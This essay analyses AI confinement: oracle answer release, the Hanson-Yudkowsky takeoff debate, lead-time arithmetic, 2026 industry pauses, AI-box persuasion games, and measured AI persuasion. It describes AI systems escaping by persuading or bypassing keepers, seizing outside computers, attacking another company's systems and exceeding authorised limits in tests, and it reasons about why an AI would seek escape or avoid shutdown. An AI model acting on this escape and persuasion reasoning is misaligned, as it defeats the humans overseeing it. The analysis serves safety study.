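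In August, about 30,000 copies of Claude were working as agents at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, carrying out tasks on their own. These agents are not boxed, since they do more than answer questions, but their use shows how much of AI research people are willing to hand over and how little of the output they then read. Automated monitors check the agents' actions before they take effect. Another system picks out roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. A human gatekeeper who read every word would be much slower, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to replace the gatekeeper with a program.

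The index measures Claude's share of the work, which is a poor guide to how much Claude speeds it up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to assess AI's work carries its own risks.

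Other estimates of the gain vary. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real improvement. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated from the code figures that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

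Making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments also need chips and electricity, which an answer alone cannot immediately supply. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. This fits Amdahl's law, under which the steps that are not sped up limit the overall gain, and is some evidence against an imminent hard takeoff. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because the slow steps are changing too. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

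One experiment suggests how far a research cycle can run without people. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to raise the strong model's performance from the weak supervisor's level toward the level it reaches when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A sealed oracle's keepers would still have to choose the problem and write the scoring rules, which was a small part of the work in this case.

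### Withholding the answers

The keepers don't have to use the AI's answers right away. They can lock an answer away, release one a month, or wait until people have adjusted to the last. Chalmers proposed slowing the clock of the computer that runs the virtual world. He also suggested building the first AIs with a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to create the next. A useful oracle therefore doesn't make a sudden transition inevitable. Whether one happens depends on the keepers' restraint.

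The keepers would have to recognise which answers were dangerous to release. They might immediately see the danger in a fast factoring method, but two chemistry results that looked harmless separately and became dangerous together would be harder to spot, especially if different people had reviewed them. The keepers would also have to keep dangerous answers secret. Strict limits on the length of answers make this harder in one respect, because anyone can remember which of 1,024 compounds the machine chose. Once an answer was published, the keepers could not take it back. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts from its own collection, but not from the computers of people who had already copied them.

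Delay can also do great harm, and that harm would be visible even when the danger of releasing an answer might not be. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a day, holding it back for three months to consider its wider effects would lead to about 90,000 preventable deaths. Few keepers would do that because of a general worry about the pace of change, and it is far from clear that they should. They could reasonably release the treatment and withhold a design for a better AI. But that requires a rule about which kinds of answer to release, and someone with the authority to enforce it even when it blocks a valuable answer.

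OpenAI has already been criticized both for withholding results and for releasing them. In September 2026 it announced that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claims without proofs. When it published the manuscripts in October, others objected that it had released too many at once. A slower release with a clear explanation of each result might have satisfied both groups, but it would have required someone to write hundreds of explanations first.

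Keepers who wanted to pace a transition would also need to know how fast it was happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose about automated AI research. Anthropic's index is one such disclosure. The Decoder reports that the company wants the world to have a verifiable option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help pace progress.

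These proposals concern AI development as a whole, but the keepers of a single oracle would also find it hard to know when to act. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. If the keepers waited for clear signs of a sudden transition before restricting the oracle's answers, they might already have released the answers that started it.

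## Whether sealing one machine matters when many are being built

Keepers who perfectly paced their own machine's answers would still have no control over anyone else's machine. Hanson, the economist who doubted that improvements would keep accelerating, thinks it is a mistake to picture a lone machine at all. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts from late 2008 and in person in 2011 (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

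Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so quickly that it far surpasses everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a summary in which Yudkowsky predicted an increase in intelligence that would be fast (weeks or hours) and local (one AI would end up far smarter than anything else around). Hanson accepts that smarter machines could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubts that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everybody else.

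### Why one project would not outrun the world

Hanson imagines an investor reading the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to sell almost nothing and keep its improvements to itself, using them to make its toolmakers more productive until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

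The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson considered this close to ideal for an UberTool. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

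Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work lacked a tight enough loop, in which a competitor's output quickly helps it produce more. A better mouse helps an engineer but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the designer.

Hanson had criticised that picture in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He wrote that people imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard each time. If the first 1% takes ten days and each later step takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before, infinitely many steps take 1,010 days in total, so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in under three years. This conclusion doesn't follow if the easiest improvements come first, and Hanson pointed out that factory workers' productivity typically improves more slowly over time.

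He also thinks people underestimate how much every part of a modern economy depends on the rest. In a 1999 essay, he complained that futurists kept imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that import nothing or a research group that needs no one else's discoveries. He allowed that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but said that groups that trade with the rest of the world become more capable still. He later compared the lone superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines forging an industry himself and waving it about in the town square.

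If Hanson is right, a project that seals its AI off from the world's software, customers and researchers will probably fall behind projects that do not. The sealed machine would then be less dangerous, but another project would likely have the most capable machine.

### Secrecy and the size of the gap

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms need one another's products, share technical standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. He thinks leaks of information are the main reason farming and industry spread to many groups, while our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Anyone who fears that one competitor will dominate the next big innovation should therefore encourage whatever narrows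 the gap.

This advice conflicts with the usual plan for a boxed AI. If the keepers hide what the machine has found and use it to build a better machine, they are running something very like UberTool, and their secrecy helps preserve any lead they gain. If they publish the findings, rivals catch up, which makes domination less likely but gives more developers a machine that should be guarded.

### Law and trade

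Hanson would rely on law, trade and competition to restrain capable machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he says that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would like in future, most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. He compares the question to choosing a country to move to. You would want cheap goods, work that used your skills, and protection from theft and violence, rather than stupid and sickly inhabitants. He argues that if robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people need not care much what the robots want.

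Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be like pensioners who have retired abroad. They would have little to sell, but they could live on their property as long as the locals respected it. Hanson expects the robots to respect human property if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

That condition requires many machines, each with a reason to fear the others. A single dominant machine would not need courts. Even with many machines, someone has to explain why the law would continue to cover people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose writer came to agree somewhat with Hanson, starts by calculating when a machine would steal. At first glance, a machine able to take someone's property would do so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what the owner could produce with it. If a plot of land is worth 100,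 stealing it costs 5 and the owner could grow 20 worth of food on it, the machine steals it. Law would prevent the theft by raising its cost above 80, perhaps because other machines would punish the thief for fear of being next.

Yudkowsky made a similar point with invented payoffs. An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead might get 10 units of value by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. Hanson replied that an AI which sees itself in a total war will naturally fight, but he wanted a reason to expect that situation. Any new technology can look like a total war once enough people believe the other side is fighting one, so treating AI as a race that only one side can survive might help start that race.

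He has also compared controlling AI to controlling a company or a government department. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as writing that such efforts work best when people base them on "actual experience with concrete fielded systems", and that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control 20th-century organisations. This gives him another reason to dislike boxes, since people learn little about how a machine misbehaves in use if nobody uses it. The argument is good for machines whose mistakes people can survive and correct, but waiting for experience is a much worse policy when a machine's first serious mistake might be irreversible.

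### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

Yudkowsky answered that whether one competitor can dominate depends on the technology, and he described three possibilities:

- *Smooth:* nobody pulls far ahead, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- *Steep:* one competitor's advantage compounds until it dominates, but only if they don't share.
- *Cliffs:* competitors may share everything up to a certain day, and whoever makes the next discovery can still take over the world.

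He thought Hanson's warning about a self-fulfilling race applied only where the landscape was steep, as he believed it was for nanotechnology. He believed that AI had cliffs instead.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky reasons that if people improve an AI at a constant rate *m*, its ability *y* grows linearly, as *y* = *mt*. If the AI improves itself at a speed proportional to its ability, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If the AI also improves its methods of improvement, he expects progress either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because a gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

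One reader objected that the equation contains no such dividing line, because *m* can take any value. At 0.07 a year, for example, ability doubles about every ten years. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by arguing that the speeds people can comfortably follow are a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall above or below it. This argument is persuasive only if nothing ties an AI to human speeds. Another reader pointed out that people do all the work on an AI at the start, and that it would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards.

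Yudkowsky's second reason is that an AI might suddenly acquire far more resources. He imagines one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent many more. If 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so have a greater effect. He compares this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can be enough to start a chain reaction.

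A box would help here, because an AI with no network connection cannot seize other people's computers and could rent them only with its keepers' help. But a box would not stop the other jump Yudkowsky expects, when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook as well as its own code. It could do that with the hardware it already had. He gives no figures, because he thinks small irregularities along the way would be amplified too much for anyone to calculate the outcome.

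Events since 2008 have contradicted some of what both Hanson and Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's 1999 essay suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anybody bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Instead, chatbots that can discuss almost any subject arrived well before software became that smart. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI became much more capable through scale, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. He now finds it more plausible that AI could stay at interesting but less than superintelligent levels for a while before any jump.

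Hanson restated his doubts in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023). He argues that a local takeover needs three conditions, each of which he considers rare: a single advance must be very large, it must be in a technology that improves abilities broadly, and one project must keep it secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would tend to advance quickly. If the first guaranteed the second, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred.

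No project has yet left all its competitors far behind, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But this is limited evidence, because the world would look much the same just before one project made a sudden leap in capability.

### What a lead is worth

The value of sealing one machine depends on how soon somebody else will have an unsealed one that is equally capable. Suppose developer A is ahead, B is four months behind, C is seven months behind and D is a year behind. If nothing else changes, the time gained depends on who takes part:

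| Developers that seal their machines | First unsealed machine as capable as A's is now |
|---|---|
| A | in 4 months |
| A and B | in 7 months |
| A, B and C | in 12 months |
| A, C and D, but not B | in 4 months |

The time gained equals the leader's lead over the nearest developer who does not seal its machine. In the last row, C and D accept all the drawbacks of sealing but add no time, because B still arrives in four months.

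Sealing may also slow A's own research. If A works at half its former pace while B continues as before, B catches up after eight months, and the most capable machine from then on is unsealed. If sealing slows A by only a tenth, B needs 40 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months if the leader works at a fraction *r* of the rival's pace. A box that slows research only slightly is therefore worth much more, provided it holds, than a strict one that makes the AI nearly useless.

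Four months could still be valuable. The keepers could use a sealed machine to find flaws in important software, and the software's owners could repair them before an unsealed machine could search for them. The keepers could also study the sealed machine.

A short lead is worth far more if AI capability can jump suddenly. In the debate, Yudkowsky imagined a state that develops artificial researchers running on chips one day before anyone else. Within an hour they might be thinking 100,000 times as fast as people, and an hour later a million times as fast. In the remaining 22 hours they could do about 2,500 years of thinking. Sealing them up would hardly help the rest of the world, because a rival's researchers could go through the same process a day later.

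### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide a rough measure of the gap. Their developers publish the numerical values that make them work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can confine the model again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, based on two models.

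Both figures are only rough estimates of how long a seal would last. Two models are a small sample, and an open-weight model that has caught up on a set of tests may still be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. Companies also have unreleased models, so the best system in existence may be further ahead than the best one on sale. But the nearest closed competitor may be only weeks behind.

The lag may change once developers seal their machines. Followers can study a released model's answers, train their own models on them, or learn that a certain approach works. These are the leaks on Hanson's list, and sealing a machine reduces them. Rivals four months behind might therefore need more than four months to catch up. They might also need less, if hearing about the sealed machine led them to work harder or take more risks to match it.

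### Who pays for confinement

A developer that seals its machine bears most of the cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose sealing would lose the developer $10 billion in sales and spare the world an expected $30 billion in damage, of which $1 billion would fall on the developer. Sealing would leave the world $20 billion better off but the developer $9 billion worse off. Competition makes this worse, as Vinge warned. In his 1998 replies, he also expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them despite huge investments in the old ones.

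Courts could shift the cost to the developer by making it pay for all the damage its machine caused. Sealing the machine would then cost the developer $10 billion and save it $30 billion. Hanson favours this kind of restraint, which needs no agreement between rivals. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay and a bad enough catastrophe would leave no court to order payment. Another remedy, from Hanson's list of conditions, is for competing firms to own large shares in one another. A firm that held a third of its rival would lose less by letting the rival go first.

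### Restrictions, pauses and pledges in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI classed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the level of cyber risk it calls Critical. The company said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This resembles a gatekeeper's rule about which questions an oracle may answer, but Astra as a whole is not in a box, since customers use it for many other kinds of work. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one with similar abilities could appear between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's rules would not cover its users.

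After its agents attacked another company's systems during a test in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on training its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A two-week delay would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead. In September, after another incident, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Unlike a pause in training, which is a delay, taking away a model's tools is a form of confinement, because the model can then act only through what it writes.

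Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This delays public access, but whether the model is also confined depends on what OpenAI allows it to do inside the company. A developer that withholds a model from customers but uses it for its own research benefits from the model's answers without sharing them, as UberTool would.

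Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense in a narrow way, since a developer with no lead gains no time by stopping alone. But if several developers follow the same rule and each believes another is close behind, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause. Hanson's warning that people can create a race by believing in it applies here whether or not AI has cliffs.

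In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development to gain "an extra year or two". That delay is three to six times as long as a four-month lead, so a developer with such a lead could not provide it alone. Everyone less than a year or two behind would have to take part, including those who publish open-weight models. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that.

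Evaluators would not gain any time by themselves, but they could help companies trust an agreement that would gain time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that anyone who shared their methods would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick that made its own machines ten times faster. An evaluator inside each company might notice such a trick. The plan would still need the remaining companies to agree, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down. If Meta carried on, the other companies would gain only as much time as their lead over Meta.

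## Whether an AI could talk its keepers into releasing it

Even if every developer agreed to seal its machines, people would still control each box. The usual plan is to keep the AI inside until its keepers are convinced it is safe. An AI that could convince them, whether or not it was safe, would therefore not need a software flaw to get out.

A keeper is also harder to secure than a program. Engineers who find a flaw in a program can repair every copy and test the repair, but nobody can list everything that might change a particular person's mind. The keeper may read the AI's output every working day for years, and the AI needs to persuade them only once.

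People so often told Yudkowsky that a keeper could always refuse to release an AI that in 2002 he offered to test the claim. No text can force a person to type a command, so someone who has decided to refuse every request would seem safe against any argument.

### The AI-box experiments

In the game Yudkowsky devised, two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. One plays a confined AI and the other plays its gatekeeper, who may resolve beforehand not to release it. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count. Real bribes and threats are forbidden. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays them a small sum. Afterwards the players announce the result, but neither may reveal anything else about the conversation unless both agree.

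Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the second game. For the first two, the players had agreed on nothing except secrecy and the minimum time, though he says he kept to the AI player's restrictions in both. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more games. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose. Yudkowsky played the AI in all five:

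| Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell (March 2002) | $10 | Released the AI |
| David McFadzean (July 2002) | $20 | Released the AI |
| Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Released the AI |
| Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Kept it in |
| D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Kept it in |

McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI, but still said he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to make him do the same. Wallace took the question seriously throughout his game but was never on the verge of opening the box, according to a remark quoted in *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky stopped playing after the two losses because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

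Justin Corwin later played the AI in 26 games and persuaded many, but not all, of his gatekeepers to release him. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two games from 2013, one in each role. As gatekeeper, Tuxedage played an 80-minute game against Fjoelsvider and did not release the AI. In the other game, SoundLogic was the gatekeeper and released the AI that Tuxedage played. The stakes were again small, since Tuxedage was offered $20 to play and $40 more for winning. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games as the AI and lost three, but still considered a gatekeeper victory the default outcome.

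More recent accounts include *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), which has a log of a game the AI won, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Nobody has a full list of games, and players may be more likely to write about a surprising release than about two uneventful hours of refusal.

### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky's five games, three of which ended in release, are too few to estimate how often a gatekeeper gives way. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. But they were far from random. At first he accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing, and later he played people who were curious and could afford the bet. Shulman has said he tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. A keeper chosen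 for caution would presumably have a different attitude.

The secrecy makes the results harder to judge. The wiki article says that secrecy is contrary to scientific method, and claims that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. Yudkowsky kept the logs secret because he expected people who read one to say they would have resisted that particular argument, and to learn nothing about how they would respond to another. Similarly, a reader of pinkgothic's log commented that anyone worried about a dangerous AI would never have done what the gatekeeper did.

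But secrecy also keeps us from knowing whether a gatekeeper released the AI for a reason that exists only in a game. For example, someone who already thought AI was dangerous might release a pretend one to draw attention to the danger. Yudkowsky says there was no special trick and that he "just did it the hard way". A reader who saw the log of the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic confirmed that it followed the rules. Neither statement rules out such a motive, which a gatekeeper could have without any prompting.

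A gatekeeper in the game also risks very little. Gatekeepers released the AI in both of Yudkowsky's low-stakes games but in only one of the three higher-stakes games, which suggests that people resist better when they have more to lose. This is weak evidence, because even if money made no difference, both refusals would fall among the three higher-stakes games 30% of the time. Much larger stakes could make release either more or less likely. A real keeper could lose far more than $5,000 by opening the box, but could also hope to gain far more from a machine that might really cure diseases.

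The person playing the AI is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, since they are no cleverer than the gatekeeper and have only an evening to work in. But the rules also take away protections that real keepers would have. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's code. The gatekeeper cannot consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may announce that a week has passed. Yudkowsky chose these conditions to test one person's resolve, and they make the game a poor model of a well-run laboratory.

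Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and his defenders can use them to support only a narrow claim. If the players reported the games honestly, a person's confidence that they will refuse to release the AI is weak evidence that they will refuse. People used to offer "I would never let it out" as a reason to trust boxes in general, but that assurance is worth something only if those who give it are nearly always right. If each gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving way, three or more releases would occur in only about one in 100,000 sets of five games. This is a good reason not to build a box that depends on one confident person, but it doesn't justify giving up boxes altogether, and Shulman, who released the AI, still favours them in some circumstances.

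### Measured persuasion by current systems

Researchers can now measure how well real AI systems persuade people, so they no longer need a person to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change unrelated to persuasion.

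The human opponents were chosen to be strong. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions, chose the topics by vote, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs were six commercial models, which were instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

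| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, after the researchers allowed for luck. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

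The advantage seems to come from the amount an AI can write. The AIs averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs lost their lead over the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

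The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

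Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and a debating system that could not match professional debaters in 2021, but both concern older technology. Other recent work by some of the same researchers is harder to dismiss. It found that conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action, and that effects on opinion did not predict effects on behaviour. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was better than people at leading others to both correct and false answers. Whether a machine is safe is also a question with a right answer, and a machine that persuades better than people might argue for the wrong one.

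### From an opinion to an open box

The participants in these experiments had no reason to resist. They were paid volunteers with no duty to keep their opinions, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The most anyone gave up was £1. A keeper under a standing order to refuse, however, may agree that the AI is honest, that it is suffering, or that it would do great good outside, and still leave the box shut. To get out, the AI would also have to persuade the keeper to break the order.

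No experiment described here measured whether training helps people resist persuasion. The debaters were coached only in persuading others, and the participants received no training. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew a lot about the topic and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Expert keepers might therefore be slightly harder to persuade, but the difference is too small to justify relying on expertise alone.

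Other differences favour the AI. Participants talked with it for a quarter of an hour, while a keeper might do so for thousands of hours, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The experiments measured average effects, but the safety of a box depends on the most persuadable person who can open it, at the moment when that person is easiest to persuade. The models tested were also far from superintelligent. A slowed-down AI tied with a debating champion, but a slowed-down superintelligence might do better.

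The experiments make it hard to defend the old assumption that a machine could not match skilled people at changing minds through text. They are much weaker evidence about how likely a trained keeper is to hold out. An average shift of 13 points in opinions about policy is consistent with a release rate of one in ten or one in a million. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system might influence the people whose job is to audit it. The experiments bear more directly on that danger, because an auditor's judgement is closer to an opinion than opening a box is, and a keeper who would never break an order might still report that the machine seems safe.

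### Safeguards for the keepers

The simplest remedy is to require several keepers to agree to any release. As with the layers of precautions around an oracle, this helps much less if the failures are not independent, and they would not be if some arguments work on almost everybody. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that the AI finds such an argument, the yearly risk stays at about 0.5% however many keepers the project adds. Choosing keepers with different backgrounds and beliefs would make a shared weakness less likely. Having them read the AI's messages separately would also help, because people who discuss a question can persuade one another.

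Yudkowsky suggested that other people try his game with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a committee whose members the AI can each talk to in secret. Nearly all the published games involve a single gatekeeper, so they don't show how much a committee helps.

Rotating the keepers limits how well the AI can get to know any one of them and how attached that keeper can become to it. It also exposes more people to the AI, which is dangerous if each can open the box alone. If one person in a hundred could be persuaded to release the AI, a project that rotates 50 keepers has a 39% chance of employing at least one such person. Rotation is therefore useful mainly when several people must agree to a release.

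A stronger arrangement gives the power to release the AI only to people who never see what it writes. The AI then cannot persuade them directly, but it could persuade someone who reads its output, and that reader could argue for its release to colleagues who trust the reader more than they would trust the AI. The experiments with strangers do not show how persuasive a trusted colleague would be. The project could reduce this risk by requiring those who can release the AI to ignore the readers' arguments and act only on tests that the AI had no part in designing.

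The separation has to be physical as well as official. Yudkowsky noted in his rules that where security is lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. Anyone who can carry a device into the room or plug in a cable has some power to release the AI, whatever their official role. Taking that power away from readers therefore depends on the same locks and hardware as the rest of the box. Even then, a reader could follow a piece of advice without realising that it will free the machine, as happens in Vinge's original story.

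Delay may be the most useful safeguard that the games leave out. Keepers could be required to spend a month away from the AI and then confirm any decision to release it before the decision takes effect. SoundLogic, who had released Tuxedage's AI, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and described it as something like a phase. Opinions also faded in the follow-up survey, although this was measured over many months and a shorter gap might achieve less. The keepers would need to avoid all contact with the AI during the month, since further conversation would give it time to renew the effect.

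Slower and shorter output would also help, but slowing the AIs down only reduced their persuasiveness to that of very good human persuaders, who still moved opinions by nearly ten points in 15 minutes.

These rules bind the keepers only as long as the organisation keeps them in force. Its managers may decide to release the AI without reading anything it has written, because a competitor is about to release something similar or because keeping it confined is losing them money, and training the gatekeepers would not prevent that.

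## Whether an AI would try to get out, and how isolation has held in tests

Keepers need rules against persuasion only if the machine tries to escape. Vinge assumed it would, though its makers would be unlikely to give it that goal on purpose. The usual reason to expect an attempt is that escaping could help a machine achieve almost any other goal.

### Why many different goals could favour escape

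In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. It could not win if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it would have a reason to break into other machines. Its designers would not have programmed either aim.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Confinement would make most of these instrumental goals harder to achieve.

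A rough count shows why a machine might have reason to stay on almost regardless of its goal. Suppose it could bring about any of 99 outcomes if it kept running, but only one if its keepers shut it down. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the hundred, there is a 99% chance that it favours one that requires the machine to stay on. But developers don't pick goals at random, so they may still find a goal compatible with shutdown even if, as the count suggests, such goals are rare among all possible goals.

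An AI might not try to leave its box even if it could do more outside. Suppose its only aim is to finish a task. It has a 90% chance of doing so inside and would be certain to succeed outside, but there is a 20% chance that its keepers would catch it leaving and shut it down. Trying to leave would lower its chance of success to 80%, so it has a reason to stay. If the task is impossible inside the box, however, it has a reason to try to leave, however small its chance of getting out.

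The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with a will to survive and dominate because evolution gave humans both. In their view, machines would have no such instinct unless somebody built it in, because they did not evolve by natural selection.

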